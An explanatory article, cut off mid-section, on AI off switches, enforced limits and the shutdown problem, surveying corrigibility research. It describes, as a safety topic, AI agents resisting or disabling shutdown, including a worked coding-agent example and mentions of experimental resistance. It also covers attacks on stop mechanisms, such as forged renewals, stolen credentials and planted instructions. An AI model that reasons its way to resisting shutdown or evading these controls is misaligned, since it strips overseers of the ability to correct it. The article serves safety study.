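# Off switches and human-defined limits for autonomous AI systems, and their reliability against software attacks

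## What are human-defined limits, and what counts as an off switch?

An off switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any mechanism that lets authorised people halt it, whether by suspending one task or cutting the power. A human-defined limit is a boundary that people set on what the system may do, what it may use, or how long it may run. Engineers have long built both into other machines, such as lifts that will not move when overloaded and factory presses with red emergency buttons. They became a practical concern for AI when developers connected language models, which by themselves only produce text, to tools that run code, spend money and change files. If a system with these tools gets a file name wrong, it may delete the wrong file, whereas a chatbot without them would only misinform its user.

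An AI agent is a system of this second sort. It plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human involvement. Most limits and off switches are software or depend on it. An agent that is good at writing software may also be good at attacking it, and so may people who want to misuse the agent.

### A coding agent and its parts

Suppose a company that runs an online shop uses an agent to fix bugs. The model, a trained network that takes in text and returns text, runs on a provider's servers. The company's own program sends the model the bug report and the relevant code, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to run the tests or rent another server, the program carries out the request, sends back the result, and reads the next reply. To do this, the program holds credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the code repository, the cloud account in which the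 company rents its machines, and the staff messaging service. The company has capped spending on the cloud account at $500 a month, and an engineer on duty has a dashboard with a stop button.

The system is the model together with its program, accounts and machines. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, also distinguishes models from systems. It defines a model as something that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters, into something people can use.

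The line between a model and the program that acts on its output determines where a halt can work. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of interruption, that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and nothing is sent until the program that holds the account acts on it. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect by itself. The program is conventional software, so the company can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

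This argument is harder to apply to the coding agent, though. "The program" is usually several programs (Perez counts the orchestrator that drives the model, the connectors to its tools, and the services behind them), and the agent's job is to write and run programs. If it can access the code or accounts that the company would use to stop it, there is little separation between the part that issues requests and the part that carries them out.

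### Limits that need the model's cooperation, and limits that do not

The company can keep the agent away from its live customer database by writing a prohibition into the agent's standing instructions and relying on the model's training to make it comply. This is a trained limit, which holds only because the model is disposed to respect it. Alternatively, the company can give the agent a credential that does not open the database. This is an enforced limit, which a mechanism outside the model imposes whatever the model outputs. The mechanism can still be part of the system, such as a filter between the model and its tools.

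Perez doubts that trained limits can secure a stop, arguing that an instruction, however firmly worded, is still only one of the considerations that affect what the model does. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about organisations: written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. A system's technical access can exceed its authorisation, and operators may widen its role over time, so the restrictions in place at launch are only partial evidence of which limits will hold later. In the shop, an engineer in a hurry could give the agent excess access just by lending it her own key, which also opens the database.

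Still, trained limits can cover harms that enforced limits cannot. Somebody has to state an enforced limit in advance, in terms a machine can check, such as a file path, a sum of money or a network address. No permission setting can express "do not make the shop harder to use for blind customers". In practice, the company has to decide for which harms it can risk relying on the model's training alone.

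That choice depends on the kind of limit. A limit on goals, on what the agent should try to bring about or avoid, is almost always a trained limit, because a mechanism outside the model can check requests and actions but cannot reliably determine the aim behind them. Limits on means are much easier to enforce. Examples are the spending cap, read-only access to a repository, and a list of the network addresses the program may contact. Security engineers call a mechanism a reference monitor if it checks every relevant action, cannot be altered by the thing it checks, and is small enough to verify. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, ranks "excessive agency", meaning more permission or autonomy than the task needs, among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends narrow permissions and human approval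 before consequential actions. Perez observes that neither halts a system that is already running.

To keep an agent from running indefinitely, the company needs limits such as a maximum number of steps or a time after which the program exits. These limits overlap with off switches, because a time limit is a stop that someone ordered in advance. Limits on the means available to the agent also help a later stop succeed. If the agent's credentials don't let it rent new machines, the company has fewer places to search when it wants to halt everything.

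### From pausing a task to cutting the power

Song and colleagues define an off switch as "a mechanism that allows for the effective shutdown of a system". Most of the difficulty is in making the shutdown effective. They list off switches among the subjects that need research, and the obstacles they name are mostly mundane. Systems run in a distributed way. After a shutdown, another system built to reduce the risk has to take over critical tasks such as driving. Engineers still have to build reliable mechanisms and integrate them. Song and colleagues then add that a system might act to prevent people from shutting it down, though the other obstacles would remain even if it never resisted.

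In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "interruptibility" to mean that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. They ask developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop and to offer a graded series of interventions, not just a choice between leaving the agent running and shutting it down. One design they describe, IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, has a "containment ladder" that first limits the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and finally uses a kill switch from which the agent does not recover.

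For the coding agent the range looks roughly like this:

| Stop | What happens | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | The program finishes its current step and waits | Servers the agent rented earlier, and jobs it scheduled |
| Redirect | The engineer changes the task in mid-run | The agent's full access |
| Throttle | The program allows one tool call a minute, or the cloud account supplies less computing power | The same actions, only slower |
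| Revoke credentials | The repository, cloud account and messaging service refuse further requests | The model's output, and software already running on rented servers |
| Isolate | The company closes the network connections of the affected machines | Computation on those machines |
| Full shutdown | The company ends the program and every machine it started | Any copy the company does not know about, and all effects already produced |

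Revoking credentials is stronger than it may sound, because the model can still produce requests but nothing executes them. Perez classes it as a hard stop and reserves "soft stop" for a collapse of the system's permissions or tool access. A full shutdown stops only what the company has listed as running. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this limit as the difference between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. If another company's software has already acted on the agent's output, switching off the agent prevents further damage but does not undo the earlier consequences.

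This is why the 2026 definition includes the word "reverse". Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that calls for rollback mechanisms as well as a way to stop the system. They also cite a Google Cloud review that proposes "agent undo stacks", bundles of actions that an operator can reverse together. Developers routinely reverse changes to code, but a message is harder to take back once staff have read it.

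### Dead man's switches and safe states

A stop button on a dashboard works only if its signal gets through, so if the network fails at the wrong moment, the agent keeps running. A dead man's switch halts the system by default, unless permission to continue keeps arriving. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) lists dead-man's controls alongside emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, and notes that in each case the ability to halt the process lies in its surroundings rather than in the process itself.

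The company could build one by issuing credentials that expire after ten minutes unless a supervising service renews them. If the connection to the supervisor were cut, the agent could then keep running for ten minutes at most. However, the agent would also halt needlessly whenever a renewal failed by accident. If each renewal has a one in a thousand chance of failing, then with 144 renewals a day, the chance of at least one needless halt is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴, or about 13% every day. If the credentials last twenty minutes and the service still tries to renew them every ten, a halt takes two failures in a row, and the daily chance drops to about 0.014%, provided the failures are independent. But extending the credentials' lifetime to reduce needless halts always lengthens the time the agent can run after losing contact, in this case to as much as twenty minutes.

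A dead man's switch also means that an attacker who wants to keep the agent running has to forge a renewal instead of blocking a stop signal. If the supervising service renews automatically without checking anything, the renewal shows only that the service is running.

A halt has to leave the system in a safe condition. The European Union's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, calls for a procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state", but he complains that the law rarely defines such a state. A workable definition is a condition in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does further harm. Cutting the power does not guarantee this. Perez notes that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release its operators meant to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order.

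Stopping software abruptly can also cause damage. If the engineer presses the button while the agent is converting the shop's order records to a new format, half the records may be left in a form the shop can no longer read. It may be safer to finish or undo the conversion before stopping. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of reverting an agent's effects to whoever controls the execution environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. Retiring an agent for good also involves exporting or deleting its data, revoking its credentials, ending its sub-agents and background tasks, releasing its cloud resources and preserving the evidence for an audit. Bengio and colleagues leave how to do this safely to future work.

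Dependence on a system makes a safe state harder to reach. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that still have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but are under strong pressure to leave it running because they have no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work make shutting the system down less disruptive.

### The stop as a chain

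A stop succeeds only if somebody notices the danger, somebody decides to act in time, the signal arrives, and the halt takes effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first two steps each succeed nine times in ten and the last two each succeed 99 times in 100, counting each step only where the one before it succeeded. Then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79.

About one in five dangerous episodes continues even though the switch itself is nearly perfect. Making both technical steps flawless would raise the probability of stopping an episode to only 0.81, while improving detection from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.87.

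Perez recounts a case in which the problem was human rather than technical. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

One remedy is to let a program trigger the halt, mainly because it can act faster than a person. Sienicki and Sienicki write that humans must detect, understand, decide and then intervene, while automated limits can act on warning signs before anyone understands the underlying problem. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori on agents that gradually break a limit through a series of small, sensible-looking steps. Their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead. If the coding agent takes a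 step every five seconds, that average is under twenty seconds of warning, which is enough time for a program to act but probably not for an engineer who has to read the log first.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the last two steps of the chain, delivery and compliance. They tested signals that agents read on web pages, ensuring that every agent saw the signal unless it had already refused its task. Agents were still not certain to halt, and the likelihood varied strongly with the underlying model. Such a signal comes from outside the agent but works only if the model complies, so it has the same weakness as a trained limit. Revoking a credential does not depend on this kind of compliance.

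### Who might attack the stop

The figures in the chain describe accidental failures. A mechanism that works in 99 out of 100 drills may fail every time against an attacker who can recreate the conditions of the one failure. An attack can also break several links at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the monitor, the dashboard and the agent all depend on the same cloud account, an attacker who takes control of that account defeats all three.

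The attack may come from the governed system itself, since almost any goal can give a system a reason to keep running. An outsider may steal a credential or plant hidden instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a bug report. An outsider may also want to trigger the stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An insider, meaning an employee with legitimate access, may widen the agent's permissions or stop its credentials from expiring. Insiders are hard to design against because someone must be able to change the limits and work the switch.

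These sources combine when an outsider takes over the coding agent and gains whatever access it has, or when an agent with a messaging account asks an employee for more access. Existing guidance covers some of these sources better than others. Bengio and colleagues say that the controls in their companion report on agents address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Those controls leave out an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues a goal that people did not intend.

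## Why might an AI system keep itself from being switched off?

An AI system can have a reason to keep running even if nobody designed it to want to survive. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, which a system adopts because it helps with its other goals. The best-known version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who describes a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. A sufficiently intelligent machine will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", Russell writes in *Human Compatible*. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the passage at length.

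An AI system might keep itself from being switched off if it pursues a goal, knows that people could shut it down, and can affect whether they do. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts such a system with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which presumably neither knows that people could shut it down nor has any way to prevent it. Whether MuZero stops therefore depends only on what people want.

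Suppose the online shop's coding agent meets all three premises. It has a 95% chance of fixing a bug if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that the engineer halts it first. If it leaves the switch alone, the chance of a fix is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it disables the switch, the chance is 95%. An agent that aims only to fix the bug will therefore disable the switch, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other task. Conitzer describes a similar effect in simple learning systems. Researchers rewarded agents for curiosity in video games. Death only sent the agents back to the start, but they avoided it because the start had become too familiar.

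Russell claims only that machines will preserve themselves given "more or less any definite objective", and Conitzer stresses the words "more or less". One obvious exception is a system whose objective is its own shutdown, and some designers have tried to use this. A more useful exception would be a system that pursues an ordinary objective but still has a reason not to interfere with its off switch.

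### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small mathematical model to look for a reason an AI system might resist being switched off. They note that earlier debate had relied largely on informal arguments, and that some people denied an AI would resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth u to the human, where u is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know u. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by announcing the action and leaving her free to press the switch or allow the action.

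Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot considers possible. If the robot defers to a perfectly rational human who knows u, she allows the action when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative. Deferring is therefore worth

E[max(u, 0)].

Since max(u, 0) is never smaller than u or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about information, which says that a free observation can't make a decision worse on average. Here the observation is the human's choice, which reveals whether u is above or below zero.

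Say the coding agent plans to redesign the checkout page. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the owner liking the change (u = +10) and 0.4 to her hating it (u = −10). Then

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the agent does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the owner will probably approve. It gains only because her decision depends on u. If lightning triggered the switch half the time regardless of u, waiting would be worth half of 2, which is 1, and the agent should act at once.

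Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way u falls, she allows a good change with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.1, deferring is worth 5, still well above the 2 from acting at once. At e = 0.4, both are worth exactly 2. This threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once, as it does whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. An agent that is 99% sure the owner will like the change will therefore defer only if she errs less than 1% of the time. An agent that is certain that u = +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by deferring, so deferring is worse for it unless the owner never errs, in which case the two are equal.

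Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not be able to switch a system off. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer comes to

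Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(u) is the chance that she allows an action worth u, and π′(u) is how steeply that chance rises with u. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The formula takes the robot's uncertainty, weighted by how closely her choices track u, and subtracts the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. When Δ is negative, the robot bypasses her if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

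A robot that is overconfident about what people want is hard to correct, but making it as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version in which the robot first gets a noisy observation of what a customer wants. They found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value, and the loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

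### What happens as the system learns

In the game, the robot can learn about u only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source to learn about u, and then decide for itself.

Using the same numbers, suppose the agent can study the owner's old emails and sales figures without losing any value, and then judge the redesign with an error rate of d. Deciding for itself is then worth 6 − 10d, while deferring is worth 6 − 10e. Once d is smaller than e, the owner's ability to switch the agent off has no value to the agent. An agent that can foresee this may want to avoid being shut down now so that it can finish learning and act later.

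This is the problem of "fully updated deference". The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The essay's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is not sure what that colour is. The AI is uncertain about human preferences, as CHAI recommends, but all the possibilities it considers are terrible. If people try to switch it off because they don't want the paperclips at all, it can only treat their alarm as evidence about the colour, because it gives zero probability to the possibility that they don't want paperclips.

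Defenders of CHAI's approach reply that if a system initially gives people's real preferences some probability, and learns them better than people could express them with a button, then its refusal to stop serves those people. On this view, the paperclip system goes wrong because it started with the wrong range of possibilities, and deference has little to do with it. This seems right, but a wrong starting point is the kind of mistake people want an off switch for. Defenders can also argue that full updating is a long way off, and that a system which still has much to learn about its users has good reason to defer in the meantime. Uncertainty would then be a useful safeguard for a while, though nobody can tell from the game how long it would last.

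### When the human and the machine see different things

A robot can also fail to defer to a perfectly rational human, even when no learning is involved. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation.

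In their main example, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

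| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best available plan, and it bypasses the human in half of all cases.

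Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, they found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often under the best plan. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages never lowers their shared payoff, but it can also reduce deference because it allows better plans in which the assistant defers more selectively. If one side can communicate everything it has seen, the other can safely make the whole decision.

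In the file example, the human gets a better result when the assistant doesn't ask, so the assistant isn't acting against her interests. But she can't tell an assistant that skips the question because it knows better from one that skips it because its goals are wrong. An owner who wants to tell them apart has to insist on being asked and accept the plan worth 1.

Garber and colleagues keep the original game's assumptions that asking carries no penalty, that the players act only once, and that both want the same outcome. Other extensions change the mathematical setting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats u as a random draw from a known distribution, so that standard game theory applies. Garber and colleagues credit this paper with relaxing the original assumption about how humans err. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean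 Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of a wider game of assistance, in which the machine can defer, block its own shutdown or shut itself down.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's agent has much the same three options, but he assumes only that its preferences are reasonably orderly, not that its goal is the human's welfare. Its shutdown button may or may not be pressed at the next step, and the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. In the basic set-up, these actions change only the probability of a press, and the agent gives up nothing by taking them.

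The First Theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other prospects are available. (A prospect here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.)
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
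- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind probability moving from one to the other.
- It looks at least one step ahead when it compares its actions.
- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Thornley proves that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the future in which the button is pressed. Even a tiny preference is enough, because the agent gives up nothing by acting on it. Causing a press is also a problem, because an agent that keeps getting itself shut down isn't very useful.

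The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows how hard it is to be neutral in every case. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two prospects and either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must prefer any improvement on X to Y, and any improvement on Y to X.

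Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long run, finding between 0 and 5 facts in either, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can be neutral about at most 6 pairs and has a preference in at least 30. The agent needs to prefer more facts to fewer to be useful, since otherwise nobody could rely on it to choose five facts over four, but this also means that it usually cares whether the button is pressed.

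In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. To address this possibility, the Third Theorem adds two assumptions to the conditions of the Second Theorem. The agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes, and it is at least sometimes patient enough to accept less now for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases give up achievement at an earlier step to prevent or cause shutdown at a later one. A more patient agent will give up more.

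For example, a patient agent that values discovering facts would rather discover none now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next. Suppose it also sees no difference between running for a final step without discovering anything and being shut down before that step. It would then give up 50 facts now to keep running for one more step and discover 101. An impatient agent would not make this trade, but it would also be poor at any job that takes planning.

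Developers could break the sixth condition of the First Theorem by training the agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley doubts that this can give much assurance. The agent might learn to dislike only the kinds of interference that the developers thought of, and nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to tell whether its aversion is general. An unusually large opportunity might also outweigh the aversion. Thornley finds no other condition that a developer could clearly break without spoiling the agent or leaving the problem in place, though he thinks impatience and incomplete preferences deserve more work. Later designs have taken up incomplete preferences in particular.

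### What the sceptics dispute

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad thinks a well-made agent could likewise prefer to shut down once asked, even if it would otherwise prefer to keep running. A request to shut down is also evidence that something may be badly wrong.

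Whether the agent resists shutdown depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Suppose continuing a task is worth +10, with one chance in a thousand of a disaster worth −500. Continuing is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 500 = 9.49. If an urgent request raises the agent's estimate of disaster to 5%, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5, and the agent prefers to stop. Any estimate above about 2% would have the same effect. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown.

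This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness. It works only if the agent believes that the person asking knows something it doesn't, and counts a disaster for people as a loss. Thorstad accepts that one could defend the theorem's pessimistic reading by assuming an agent that is badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them. But he thinks that assumption needs a separate argument, and that Thornley's case for expecting imperfect alignment falls well short of establishing it. Thornley wants a guarantee that holds even if alignment fails, so they partly disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

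A further objection to the original instrumental argument is that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it reach its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The coding agent that disabled its switch to gain 9.5 percentage points cared only about the bug. If it also gave enough weight to obeying the engineer, it would leave the switch enabled. So the argument shows that an agent has a reason to preserve itself, but not how strong that reason is compared with everything else the agent values.

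Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that AI systems will usually avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues (2021) argued that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions (the rules that score an agent's results) favour keeping options open, which shutdown does not do. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) applied the idea to trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. They then consider an unfamiliar situation where the agent can either shut down or move to states it can keep returning to.

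For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of those recurring states gives another function that fits the training equally well. Under this new function, shutdown is no longer best if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Each additional recurring state allows another swap, so with enough of them, the probability that the agent favours shutdown becomes arbitrarily low.

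Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new. He points to evidence that modern systems also learn general features that carry over to new cases. This is a good objection to the theorem as stated, but it doesn't show that systems have learned the right lesson about shutdown. Thorstad himself thinks it reasonable to worry that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests.

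### Which premises hold for language models?

For language models, the least secure premise is that the system pursues a goal. Conitzer points out that a goal given in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions. This could make a model less fixed on a single goal than Russell's coffee machine. But if training has taught a model always to complete every objective it receives, it may delay a shutdown to finish the job, even when its instructions give the shutdown priority.

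Thorstad expects language models' grasp of morality to help. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, which the simple agents in older examples of misdirected goals did not. But the refusal is weak evidence about what the model would do as an agent with tools and a half-finished task. The same caution applies to evidence on the other side, such as the tests Thornley cites in which language models sometimes expressed a desire to avoid shutdown.

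The premise that the system knows about the switch is easier to meet. Language models learn from text in which people discuss off switches at length, and an agent that reads a company's documents may find a description of its own off switch. An agent may still be unaware of a particular switch, but keeping it unaware becomes harder as it reads more of the company's files.

The strength of the sceptics' case depends on what the switch is for. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Many ordinary goals give an agent reason to avoid causing one. But a coding agent that ignores a halt for ten minutes to finish a database conversion has no such reason to stop. It might do no lasting harm, but the engineer's switch would still have failed. Thorstad does not expect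 sceptics to deny that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some experiments, or that some future ones will do so without substantial intervention.

Whether a system can affect its off switch depends much more on its access than on what the model has learned to value. The shop's agent gets its access from its programs and credentials, and the company can check some of that without working out what the agent is trying to achieve.

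## Can an AI system be built to accept being switched off?

Restricting an agent's access makes it harder for the agent to interfere with its off switch, but the agent may still have a reason to interfere. Researchers have also tried to remove that reason by designing agents that would accept shutdown even if they could prevent it. Several of these designs work in small mathematical models, but each has a known failure or depends on something that nobody yet knows how to guarantee in a real system. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on reducing resistance to shutdown but have not found a robust solution.

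### What a corrigible system has to do

Much of this work starts from requirements set out in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least tells the programmers. The system also preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so it may create other agents only if those are corrigible too.

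The last two duties are easy to overlook. Suppose the online shop's coding agent notices that an attacker has found a way to disable its stop button. An agent that merely doesn't resist shutdown has no reason to report this. Or suppose the agent writes a script that runs every night on a rented server. If the script never checks for a stop signal, it will keep running after the engineer halts the agent.

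For the special case of a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues list five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not try to cause one.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They also doubted that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button would produce one. If an agent has a reason to deceive people but is penalized for it, it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a program that runs such a search, even if its builders expect the search to fail. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to deceive people.

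### Making the agent indifferent

One way to remove the incentive is to make shutdown as valuable to the agent as continuing. If the coding agent expects to gain 100 by continuing and 1 by shutting down when asked, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch. If the company raises the value of shutdown to 150, the agent has a reason to get the switch pressed, perhaps by doing damage until somebody stops it. Setting the value at exactly 100 removes both reasons, but only until the value of continuing changes. If an easier bug arrives and continuing becomes worth 120, the agent again has a reason to keep the switch from being pressed.

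Utility indifference solves this by recalculating the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined people guarding against a powerful AI by keeping a finger on a detonator. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he asked what would change if it were indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button:

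correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does.

In the example, the correction is 100 − 1 = 99, which makes shutdown worth 1 + 99 = 100, the same as continuing. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when it sees the button pressed, and that beforehand it will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

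This also means that the agent will not accept any loss to keep the switch working. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists three aims for the method: the AI should have an incentive to preserve the switch, no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. The correction conflicts with the first aim. Suppose the coding agent could block the attacker's route to the stop button, but would lose 0.1 from its score because of the time taken from fixing bugs. If it does nothing, the attacker will disable the button, and the agent will keep running after a press. Suppose this outcome scores −1,000 on the part of the agent's goal that covers shutdown.

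| | Value of continuing | Value after a press, before correction | Correction | Total, pressed or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the switch | 99.9 | 1 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| Leave it exposed | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves the switch exposed because that is worth 0.1 more. Replacing −1,000 with −1,000,000 would not change this choice, because the correction fully compensates the agent for whatever goes wrong after a press. For the same reason, it would not spend any time making its nightly script obey a stop signal, and it would delete its own shutdown code if that saved time. The agent would not help an attacker disable the switch or help the company protect it.

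A subtler failure is that the agent behaves as if nobody will press the button when it doesn't yet know whether anyone will. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Because the agent acts as if the button will stay unpressed, it values this plan at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

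An agent that reasons like this could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail. If it can't reach its own button, it could commit to doing something destructive after a bad result so that people press the button for it. Soares and colleagues think this might be fixed by changing how the agent reasons about what would have happened without a press. They are less hopeful about fixing the agent's failure to protect the switch, because compensating the agent is central to the method. Armstrong's later version avoids that failure, but they report that it still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

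### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Utility indifference assumes that designers can write down what the agent values. Many agents instead learn from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and interruptions can distort what they learn. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) introduced work on this problem by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong. An agent that expects rewards from a sequence of actions may gradually learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the button used to interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent, roughly, as one that does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

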